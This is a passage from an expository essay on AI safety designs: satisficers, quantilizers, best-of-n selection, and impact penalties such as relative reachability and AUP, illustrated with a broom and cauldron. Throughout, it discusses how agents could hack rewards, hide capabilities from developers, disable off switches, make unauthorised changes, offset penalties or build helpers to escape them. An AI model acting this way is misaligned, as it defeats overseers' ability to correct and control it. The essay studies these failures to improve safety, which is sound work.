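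Limiting the task greatly reduces how much the AI has to care about people, but not to zero. A score that counts only the cauldron gives people's welfare no weight, so its α is exactly 0. To raise α, a designer has to include people's welfare in the score, and a measurable substitute protects them less than welfare itself would. If half the substitute's weight falls on something that people's share of resources doesn't affect, an α of 0.9 on the substitute protects them only as much as an α of about 0.82 on their actual welfare.

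### Several AI systems at once

AI systems competing for human help would bid against each other, but in Mohseni's model this can raise people's share of the resources only to 1 − θ, the limit in the earlier table. That is a tenth if θ is 0.9 and nothing if θ is 1. Copies of one model might also bargain as a single party instead of competing.

In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) suggests another way rivalry between AIs would protect people. An AI might stop a rival from exterminating people if it thought their extinction would benefit the rival more than itself. This could happen, but the dissertation doesn't model how often. If all the strong AI systems would gain by removing people, they could agree to do it and share the gains.

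Competition could also favour the AIs that leave people the least. Mohseni supposes that variants of an AI spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves people a quarter of its resources, while a misaligned one leaves them nothing and so spreads faster, unless monitors catch and punish it. If the penalty is half its resources, they have to catch it more than half the time to stop it from spreading faster than the aligned variant.

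If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, they become less reliable as misaligned variants spread among them. If monitors catch 90 percent of offenders when nearly all monitors are aligned, and proportionally fewer as the aligned share falls, misaligned variants die out when they start below about 44 percent of the population and take over when they start above it. One generous AI wouldn't be enough to protect people. Even when every AI cares about people to some degree, each would rather another AI provided for them. An AI that gives less keeps more and grows, so people's share eventually falls to 1/*s* or lower.

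Today, developers decide which models to copy and which to retire. Mohseni counts their decisions as a form of punishment and accepts that the process is more like breeding animals than natural selection. But developers have to be able to tell which models to retire. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI would have a reason to hide its abilities whether or not it was aligned, so hiding them wouldn't be evidence of bad goals.

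### Law, and AI systems that need nothing from people

Pensioners live on what they own, even if nobody needs their work. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni cites, argues that people could live the same way alongside AI, as long as everyone accepted the same law. AI systems that traded with each other would presumably want property law too, and might worry that whoever took people's savings would take theirs next.

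But a legal system can protect most owners and still take property from some of them. Salib and Goldstein cite Portugal, where the Inquisition confiscated the property of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Other merchants became reluctant to do business there, which damaged the country's trade, but the confiscations continued. Mohseni adds that once people have no leverage, someone else has to enforce the law. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. If a built-in constraint makes the AI obey the law, that constraint is itself a form of alignment.

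*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AI systems legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive people. Mohseni also credits Barnett with the argument that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them, for example by forcing them to work. Satisfying people who want only goods and services would take few resources, so an AI with a bounded goal would gain little by taking what they have.

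Mohseni largely agrees. If the AI can get everything it wants without using anything people have, people lose nothing when trade ends and are as well off as they were before AI. But an AI with an open-ended goal could make people poorer without attacking anyone, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. A bounded goal makes this much less likely, but Mohseni shows that even an AI with a bounded goal can have a reason to stop people from correcting it. For example, a broom that had filled its cauldron would have little use for land, but it would still have a reason to stop Mickey from telling it to empty the cauldron.

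## Agents that aim for good enough

The broom keeps taking precautions because it always prefers a 0.9999 chance of a full cauldron to a 0.999 chance. Mickey could keep the broom's scoring the same but have it settle for an option that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing" in 1956. According to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), Simon thought real agents have too little information, computing power and time to find the best possible future, so they look for an adequate one.

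A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan *a* whose expected utility reaches a threshold *t*:

EU(*a*) ≥ *t*

In a 2016 talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor gives the example of a robot that makes sandwiches. If it walks over and makes one, it succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, but if it first stops people from switching it off, it might succeed 99.9999 percent. A maximiser picks the second plan, while a satisficer with a threshold of 99.9 percent can stop searching as soon as it finds the first.

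### What passes the threshold

But the satisficer may also pick the second plan, because the threshold excludes only plans that score too low. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine telling a clever system to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9 percent chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, and that plan may well meet the threshold. Bostrom, who suggested satisficing for AI, acknowledges this flaw. The rule works if the agent thinks of easy plans before extreme ones, so people's safety depends on the order in which it considers plans.

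One dangerous plan that is easy to think of is to build a second machine that maximises the chance of a full cauldron. If any plan can pass the threshold, the best plan can too, so a competent maximiser will pass it. Suppose the broom's threshold is 0.99, it has a 0.995 chance of building the helper correctly, and the helper would then succeed with probability 0.9999. The plan has about a 0.995 chance of success, so the broom may accept it. It may equally accept a plan to rewrite itself as a maximiser. A satisficer has no particular reason to choose or avoid either plan.

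A threshold set too high can rule out the safe plans. If ordinary research has a 0.6 chance of curing a cancer and the designer asks for 0.9, only plans with more laboratories, computers or test subjects will pass. So the designer has to know roughly what safe plans can achieve before setting the threshold. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) reports a mild version of this in a simple learning program that repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. When its satisfaction level is too high, it keeps exploring indefinitely. That program can only try the actions on its list, but a capable agent could look for new ones.

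Designers can also set thresholds for safety itself. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) does this for language models, on the hypothesis that an answer is often acceptable once its harmlessness score passes a certain level. Such a threshold helps only with harms that the score measures.

### Picking at random from the best plans

Taylor proposed another kind of agent, the quantilizer, in a paper that MIRI announced in 2015. The paper's abstract describes a maximiser that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would draw its trades from a range that people trust, such as those human traders make, and favour the more profitable ones. It works in three steps:

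1. The designer chooses a base distribution *D*, which gives each action a probability. It might describe what people do when someone asks them to perform the task.
2. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility.
3. It keeps the best fraction *q* of the distribution and picks an action from it at random, in proportion to the base probabilities.

Suppose people who have to fill a cauldron behave as in the second column below, and the broom uses a *q* of 0.1:

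| Action | Base probability | Chance of a full cauldron | Probability that the quantilizer picks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep pouring and flood the workshop | 0.001 | 0.9999 | 0.01 |
| Fill the cauldron and check for leaks | 0.059 | 0.999 | 0.59 |
| Fill the cauldron and go home | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Pour in a few pails and wander off | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

A maximiser would always flood the workshop. The quantilizer floods it one time in a hundred, which is ten times as often as people do. Its average chance of filling the cauldron is 0.995, compared with about 0.8 for people.

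Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the mathematics. If an action lies entirely within the best fraction, the quantilizer picks it with probability *D*(*a*)/*q*. An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over, and all lower-ranked actions get zero. So for every action,

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*

where *Q*(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Now let *h*(*a*) be the harm an action does, which is never less than zero. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

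Σ *Q*(*a*) × *h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) × *h*(*a*)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm from the base distribution. With a *q* of 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of a person acting from the base distribution. If that person would take a catastrophic action one time in a billion, the quantilizer would take it at most one time in ten million.

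The bound holds even if nobody identifies the catastrophic action or writes down *h*, so unlike a list of forbidden actions, it covers harms that no one foresaw, provided they are rare enough in the base distribution. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy under the pessimistic assumption that the harms fall on whichever actions are least convenient for the agent, as long as the average action from the base distribution does little expected harm.

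However, the designer has to count harms separately from benefits. Suppose nine in ten ordinary plans have a hidden benefit worth 1 and the tenth has a hidden harm of 9. The average hidden effect is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless, but a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 might pick the harmful plan every time. Carey shows that if hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only an agent that imitates the whole base distribution has any guarantee.

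### Many choices in a row

If the quantilizer has a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe with each choice, its chance of causing at least one over a million independent choices could be almost one in ten. For a person who made the same number of choices, the chance would be about one in a thousand.

The protection can disappear if a harmful plan has several steps and the agent quantilizes each step separately. Suppose seizing a power station takes five steps, and a person would take each step one time in a hundred. They would then complete all five once in ten billion tries. With a *q* of 0.01, the quantilizer could take each step with certainty if that step always ranks highest. The designer can restore the bound by having the agent rank whole plans instead of single steps, which limits the chance of a seizure to one in a hundred million. But the agent then needs a base distribution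 over whole plans, including how people would respond to whatever happens along the way.

### Finding a base distribution to trust

According to Taylor and colleagues, the main difficulty is finding a base distribution that is safe to sample from and whose best 1 percent will probably solve the task. Human behaviour is the obvious candidate, but it includes some of the things a designer would want to prevent. If one research group in a hundred, asked to cure a cancer, would train the most powerful AI it could and set it to work on the problem, a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.01 might choose that plan every time. A quantilizer can therefore also choose to build the maximising helper that meets a satisficer's threshold, unless that plan is rare in the base distribution.

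In practice the designer would probably have to use a model that had learned to imitate people, and such a model makes mistakes. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied a closely related method that developers use to train language models. It rewards an agent for good results but limits how far its behaviour can depart from that of an imitative model. In unfamiliar situations, a careful imitator has to give some probability to actions that people would never take, because it hasn't seen enough data to rule them out. The agent can then make these actions far more likely. Cohen and colleagues prove that when an unprecedented situation and the agent's goal are both simple to describe, the agent can switch to a nearly optimal policy while using little of the departure it is allowed. More training data barely helps, because simple new situations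 keep turning up.

They tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent based on the model played a teacher in a written conversation, while the model itself played the student. The agent's reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent could depart from the model's usual behaviour by a total of 10 or 20 nats. A nat is a unit of information, and 10 nats are enough to make a behaviour about 22,000 times as likely, much like a *q* of 1/22,000.

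The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once the conversation had fallen silent, keeping it silent used very little of the budget. Another language model compared the transcripts and judged the original model the better teacher in 85 percent of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89 percent with the 20-nat agent. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human-written conversations contains a teacher who stays silent, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than its budget suggested. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the silence was at least as frequent, although the budget per word was smaller. A designer should therefore limit the total departure over the agent's whole life, as with the five steps at the power station.

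Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that considers every plausible model of the people it learned from. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns, and it asks for help when the models' probabilities differ. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never takes an action that those people never take. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator, or a good approximation of it, at a practical scale.

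### Tasks that people almost never manage

The bound applies to success as well as to harm. If an action from the base distribution achieves the task with probability *p*, a quantilizer achieves it with probability at most *p*/*q*. For an easy task this hardly matters. But suppose only one in a million of the plans people come up with would cure the cancer, and one in a billion would cause a catastrophe:

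| *q* | Highest possible chance of a cure | Highest possible chance of a catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

The quantilizer is useful here only if *q* is about one in a million, and a *q* that small removes most of its protection. Its safety then depends on how many of the plans that work are dangerous. If people were as likely to hit on a dangerous cure as on a safe one, half the successful plans would be dangerous, and no choice of *q* would separate the safe plans from the dangerous ones.

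Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people can already do fairly well and would like done somewhat better. A search for a counterexample to the claim that no safe task exists could start with these tasks, though it would still require a base distribution that people had reason to trust. Quantilizers help much less with the tasks Soares and Benson-Tilsen had in mind, which no one has yet managed to do.

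### Tests on learned systems

Carey compared quantilizers with imitators and maximisers in three simple computer games, giving each maximiser a score that differed from what the designer wanted. In pinball, for instance, players can score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring fraction of human games: 901 games of driving a car up a hill, 3,835 of making a one-legged robot hop, and 380 of pinball. All three maximisers exploited their scores and did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better. But only the hopping quantilizer with a *q* of 0.01 clearly beat imitation. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitators, even though pinball was the only game where the theory offered a guarantee.

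Recent experiments mostly use a related method called best-of-*n*, in which a model produces *n* candidate answers and a scoring program picks the highest-scoring one. An answer can win only if the model produces it, so its chance of winning is at most *n* times its chance of appearing in a single draw. Thus *n* plays the same role as 1/*q*. When the scores contain errors, a larger *n* makes the winner more likely to be an answer whose score is much too high.

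In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that as the number of candidates *n* grows, the true quality of the winner either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Often it rises and then falls. In one experiment they used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the score misleading only for the highest-scoring 5 percent. With about 50 or more candidates, true quality increased by about 10 percent under softened selection, which gives high-scoring answers better odds but doesn't always pick the top one. They needed some true scores to decide how much to soften the selection. Getting those scores is practical when a slower, better judge is available, but not when the error to avoid is a catastrophe.

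*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which tries to make best-of-*n* selection more pessimistic, cites earlier work in which combining several scoring models also reduced this kind of error but didn't eliminate it.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested softened selection on simulated robot arms. The robots had to move objects without breaking safety rules, such as avoiding contact with a person's hand. At each decision, a model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator with deliberate faults scored them for progress and safety. The study covered 60 tasks, with ten attempts at each. Robots that used the model's first proposal completed 43.8 percent of attempts safely and broke a rule in 10.3 percent. With 75 proposals, the results were:

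| Fault in the simulator | Always taking the top score | Best softened setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% safe, 7.8% with violations | 53.0% safe, 5.2% with violations |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% safe, 9.5% with violations | 52.2% safe, 7.2% with violations |
| Wrong object positions | 44.5% safe, 9.8% with violations | 45.8% safe, 8.2% with violations |

Softening helped a little in each case, but the best setting differed from fault to fault, and some of the gain may be due to chance or to picking the best of several settings afterwards. Khattar and colleagues call softening a modest mitigation. They also tried a rule that rejected every movement the simulator predicted to be unsafe. When the simulator had the wrong object positions, unsafe movements got through in 95 decisions with 5 proposals and in 161 with 75. The larger search found more unsafe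 movements that the simulator predicted to be safe, and no filter that relied on the same simulator could have caught them.

### Keeping a mild agent mild

Satisficers and quantilizers are both attempts at what Taylor and colleagues call mild optimisation, in which an agent achieves its goal fairly well, with fairly high probability, using plans that are no cleverer than necessary. Some programs already have limits of this kind. For example, game designers restrict how many moves ahead a computer opponent can search so that people can enjoy playing against it. Many other AI systems are mild only because they lack the ability to optimise harder, and this limit disappears as they improve. A designer might penalise an agent for optimising too hard, but Taylor and colleagues knew of no good way to measure how hard it is optimising.

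Taylor and colleagues also point out that the problem would be much simpler if designers could build an agent that didn't modify itself or hand its computation over to something in the outside world. Designers could then adjust its abilities until it was just capable enough for the job. Otherwise, a mild agent may acquire more resources and stop being mild, which Taylor and colleagues treat as an unsolved problem. The experiments provide no evidence about this problem because the robot arms and the hopping robot couldn't have built a stronger optimiser.

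A simple ban on building optimisers would forbid too much, since a cancer researcher needs software that searches for promising molecules or fits curves to data. The designer would have to define the difference between that software and a dangerous maximiser. The ban would also have to cover other people's work, because an agent that never modified itself or wrote any code could still persuade a company to build the maximiser.

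## Penalties for side effects

Satisficing and quantilizing both limit how hard an agent pursues its score. An impact penalty leaves the agent a maximiser, but subtracts points when it changes the world in ways the task didn't call for. Mickey's broom would still get 1 for a full cauldron, but it would lose points for a flooded workshop, a drained stream or a broken jar, even though Mickey never mentioned them. A list of forbidden actions covers only what its author thought of, while a working penalty would also cover side effects nobody had listed, so nobody would have to write down everything people value.

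In its general form, the agent's score at each step is

task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

where *d* measures how far the world has moved from some baseline and λ is the weight of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate the weight with two errands. One agent is in a hurry to cross a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Another has to make an omelette. With a suitable λ, breaking the vase costs more than the time it saves, while breaking the eggs costs less than the omelette is worth. A flat ban on irreversible changes would forbid the omelette.

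### Compared with what?

The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, but this penalizes the agent even for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, while the agent's task is only to walk to a goal square. The starting state can't be restored once the customer has eaten, so the agent has a reason to take the sushi off the belt to avoid the penalty. A more capable agent with this baseline would have a reason to stop people from doing anything they couldn't undo.

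A designer can instead use as the baseline the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer then eats the sushi in both cases, so the agent leaves it alone. But this baseline fails when the task is to prevent something. In another environment, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized at every later step if the vase is intact. It therefore collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt so that it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. An AI that had cured a cancer under such a penalty would have a reason to make sure the patients died anyway.

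The stepwise inaction baseline, introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), removes that reason. It compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent may be penalized once for saving the vase, but from then on the intact vase is part of the baseline.

A comparison one step ahead misses delayed harm, though. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage too, so the agent isn't penalized. Designers can address this with rollouts, in which the program predicts what would follow if the agent took the action and then stayed idle, and compares that with what would follow if it stayed idle throughout.

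Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. A penalty measured against doing nothing would therefore ignore coffee the agent spills on the seats, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, add that such an agent might take its hands off the wheel because that looked like the least disruptive option. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is hard to define such a baseline without referring to the task.

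### Counting the states that remain within reach

The designer also has to decide how to measure the distance from the baseline. One option is to check whether the agent can still return to it. But this gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which looks at every state the agent might want to reach:

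d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, *x*) − R(current, *x*), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states *x*. R(*s*, *x*) is γⁿ if the agent needs *n* steps to get from *s* to *x*, and 0 if it can't get there. Only irreversible losses count when γ is 1, but delays also count when γ is slightly lower.

Suppose the broom is in a workshop with six squares:

| Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broom | Glass jar | Cauldron |
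| Empty | Empty | Empty |

The broom has to reach the cauldron. The direct route takes two moves but smashes the jar, while the route around the jar takes four. The workshop has 11 possible states, because the broom can be on any of five squares while the jar is whole and on any of six once it is smashed. Smashing the jar makes the five states with a whole jar unreachable, so with γ at 1 the direct route gets a penalty of 5/11, or about 0.45, and the longer route gets none.

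Under this measure, the penalty grows with the damage, but the increases soon become tiny. In a storeroom with a hundred jars, each whole or broken, breaking one jar halves the number of states the agent can reach, for a penalty of about 0.5. The second adds 0.25 and the tenth only 0.001. An agent with a good reason to break ten jars would have little reason to spare the other ninety. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about, and learning the weights from human feedback. That might help, but it puts human values back into the specification.

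### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method that Turner and colleagues propose, uses goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which can be unrelated to the task and even random. The agent pays whenever an action changes its ability to meet them:

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The score for a step is then

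R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

where R is the task reward and Scale(*s*) is the sum of all the Qᵢ(*s*, ∅), which stops the units of the auxiliary goals from affecting the result.

The idea is that designers will probably get the task wrong and want to correct it. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one its designers should have given it. If the robot preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals, it will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even though nobody knows which one that is.

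In the workshop, let the auxiliary goals be to stand in the bottom left corner, to stand in the bottom right corner, and to polish the jar, which takes one step from any square beside it. Each is worth 0.99ⁿ, where *n* is the number of steps the broom would still need after its move. Without the scaling, the first move works out as follows:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Move right and smash the jar | Move down |
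| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand in the bottom left corner | 0.990 | 0.980 | 1 |
| Stand in the bottom right corner | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Polish the jar | 0.990 | 0 | 0.980 |
| Penalty (total absolute change) | 0 | 1.010 | 0.030 |

Every move adds a little to the penalty, because it takes the broom nearer to some goals and further from others. The total penalty is 1.03 for the direct route, which smashes the jar, and 0.12 for the route around it. If the broom gets 1 for reaching the cauldron and loses 0.01 per move, the direct route scores 0.98 − 1.03λ, the route around the jar scores 0.96 − 0.12λ, and standing still scores 0. So the broom smashes the jar if λ is below about 0.022, goes around it if λ is between about 0.022 and 8, and stands still if λ is above about 8.

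The penalty's effect depends on the choice of auxiliary goals. Without the polishing goal, the penalty would be 0.04 for the direct way and 0.08 for the way round, so it would favour smashing the jar. Turner and colleagues generated their goals by giving every state a random reward, so most goals distinguished a state with a side effect from one without. In one of their tests, five such goals were enough.

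The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, the agent could disable its off switch without being penalized, because avoiding shutdown counts as a gain for almost any goal.

### Tests in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tried AUP in five gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of a few squares, using 30 random auxiliary goals and a λ of 0.67. Each test had a side effect that the agent's reward didn't mention:

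| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling an off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

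The version of relative reachability tested failed two of the five tests because it used the older inaction baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five with their design choices.

Krakovna and colleagues compared all the combinations of baseline and measure, and found that both relative reachability and AUP avoided interference and offsetting when they used the stepwise baseline. They also found that a bad penalty can be worse than none. On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, agents without a penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi restaurant and 0.98 with the vase on the belt, while several of the penalised agents scored 0. Both sets of experiments gave most of the agents a perfect model of their world. Krakovna and colleagues also picked the best λ for each penalty and environment, using scores that a real designer wouldn't have.

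### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley's test, SafeLife, is much less predictable. It uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. It gets no points for green patterns, and its side-effect score is the difference between the green cells at the end and what they would have been without the agent. Some levels also contain spawners that keep producing yellow cells at random.

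Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a simple penalty of λ for each cell that differed from its starting state. These were the average results when the agents had to remove red cells near spawners, with each number a fraction of the maximum:

| λ | Task completed | Effect on green cells | Effect on yellow cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
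| 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

A yellow score of about 0.1 is noise. With λ at 0.5, the agents spared slightly more of the green cells but suppressed nearly all the yellow ones, which had kept moving the board away from its starting state. This is the sushi problem again, but here the agents learned the behavior themselves. With λ at 1.5, they did almost nothing.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP on SafeLife with only one auxiliary goal. They let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a small neural network to compress what it saw into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The results, compared with an agent that had no penalty, were:

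| Task | Reward | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns near spawners | 111% | 39% |

This is a surprisingly good result for an auxiliary goal that nobody designed to protect green cells. But the agents were playing the same few levels they had trained on. With a high enough λ the agent stopped moving, and the method did worse with four or eight auxiliary goals, which Turner and colleagues couldn't explain. They warn developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty. The SafeLife agents were too weak to look for ways around theirs, so we can't tell from their scores how well it would restrain a capable agent.

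### Side effects of language-model agents

Work on today's agents, which use a language model to operate software, has moved from general penalties towards explicit permissions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task listed the changes its user had authorised, and a program counted any other changes the model made. The models met the goal in 89.2 percent of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2 percent. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8 percent also included an unauthorised change, which a test of success alone would have missed.

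Many of the unauthorised changes came from ambiguous requests, such as one to forward Alice's email when she had sent two with the same subject. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but acted without asking in 38.8 percent of them. On the unambiguous tasks, only 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The count measures breaches of permission, not harm, so a stray comment on an internal ticket counts as much as a message to the wrong customer.

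In a smaller trial with three models, a policy of asking for confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent but lowered the success rate by 13 to 17 percentage points. An agent that always asked would never make an unauthorised change, just as a broom with a very large λ never breaks a jar.

Some newer safeguards use reversibility, as relative reachability does. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one called POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to undo. It also describes a standard that lets tool providers label their tools as read-only or destructive, though the labels are only advisory. Permissions and labels, like the lists of allowed plans that Arbital recommends, depend on what people can specify in advance.

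### Choosing the weight

A designer who doesn't know the right λ could start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful. This works well in the workshop, where the broom starts walking round the jar when λ falls to about 8. The designer can stop there, well above 0.022.

Gradually lowering λ, the weight on the impact penalty, works less well for hard tasks. Suppose ordinary cancer research has a 0.6 chance of success and an impact of 1, while seizing the world's laboratories would make success certain and has an impact of 10. Ordinary research becomes better than doing nothing once λ falls below 0.6, and the seizure becomes the better plan only below about 0.04. But if ordinary research has only a 0.01 chance of success, it isn't worthwhile until λ falls below 0.01, and the AI would already choose the seizure just below 0.1. To prevent this, the seizure's impact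 would have to be more than 100 times that of ordinary research, because its chance of success is 100 times as high. Like quantilizers, impact penalties protect people best when safe plans already work fairly well.

Some tasks also have large effects when everything goes right. A cure for cancer would change millions of lives, and if the measure registers those changes, λ has to be low enough to permit them. A λ that low may also permit unwanted changes of the same size. In the 2019 gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the game, so the agent could no longer meet any auxiliary goal. After the penalty for this, the reward for finishing was 1 − λ, and an agent with a λ above 1 never finished.

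*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the AUP penalty to language-model agents. The method raises the penalty's weight after each observed violation and lowers it after safe actions, until violations are as rare as the user has specified. It is useful only for mistakes that people can detect and survive.

### Large changes in small steps

An agent may be able to reduce its penalty by spreading a change over time. A version of AUP that looked only one step ahead failed the off-switch test. Suppose its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the discount factor γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250, while doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though the agent would be shut down if it kept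 doing nothing. Rollouts fix this by comparing staying on with staying idle until the shutdown happens.

The scaling also lets an agent reduce its total penalty by splitting a large gain in ability into smaller steps. If an agent multiplied all its auxiliary abilities by 1,024 in one step, its scaled penalty would be 1,023. If it doubled them ten times instead, the penalty would be 1 for each doubling, or 10 in total, because Scale grows along with its abilities. A fixed scale prevents this, but the designer has to choose the right scale in advance.

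### Charging the agent for power

A designer can directly penalize the pursuit of extra resources by making the agent's own task the auxiliary goal and penalizing only gains. The agent can then do its task, but it loses points for becoming better able to do it. If extra laboratories would raise the chance of a cure from 0.6 to 1, they add 0.4 to the agent's score and subtract 0.4λ, so the agent scores higher without them whenever λ is above 1. In theory, this produces the kind of machine Benson-Tilsen and Soares asked for, one with no reason to accumulate resources, and it doesn't require a description of human values.

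But ability here means what the agent could achieve if it did its best. An AI that could seize the laboratories tomorrow is already able to cure the cancer, so seizing them hardly changes its ability. The penalty would therefore barely deter a strong agent, though it would deter a weak one, for which the laboratories are a real gain.

One repair divides the gain in ability by what the agent would lose if it idled for a step. For a very capable agent both numbers are tiny, but their ratio is about 1, so each step of its best plan incurs a penalty of about λ. In the off-switch test, an agent with this penalty resisted shutdown only when λ was 0.125 or less, compared with 1 or less for the one-step version of AUP. But the repaired penalty applies to efficient plans whether or not they are dangerous. A broom whose best plan is to carry a pail is penalized as much per step as an AI whose best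 plan is to seize a laboratory. It is not known whether the plans that remain attractive are mild.

Even a perfect measure of power would not prevent accidents such as a cure that poisons people. With ordinary auxiliary goals, the deaths would affect the penalty only if they changed what the AI itself could do. Turner and colleagues accept that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary goals don't reflect.

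### Getting another agent to do it

These penalties depend on what the agent itself could do, so it can lower them by giving power to another agent. Suppose the broom's only auxiliary goal is to ring a bell three squares away. It builds a helper from spare parts while staying the same distance from the bell, so it incurs no penalty. It programs the helper to stand still for two turns and then do whatever makes a full cauldron most likely. From then on the broom does nothing, which never incurs a penalty under the stepwise baseline, while the helper floods the village.

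Rollouts make this harder because they predict what the helper will do while the broom is idle. But the broom can program the helper to keep the bell exactly three steps away from the broom and otherwise act freely. More auxiliary goals would restrict the helper further, but an agent capable enough to be dangerous would probably be good at meeting many conditions at once. Using the broom's own task as the auxiliary goal doesn't solve the problem either, since the helper could hold the broom back just enough to keep the broom's ability to do that task unchanged.

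Defenders of impact penalties reply that with suitable auxiliary goals, the rollouts would reveal the helper's effects and the broom would be penalised for them. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, in *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, answers that the penalty for building the helper must also be larger than the penalty for doing without it. If building the helper incurs a single penalty of 0.5, and the broom would otherwise incur 0.01 per step for a thousand steps, the helper reduces the broom's total penalty by 9.5. A designer might want to penalise building helpers directly, but Armstrong doubts that anyone can define a helper in general. The broom could get the same result by setting a boulder rolling towards the sluice.

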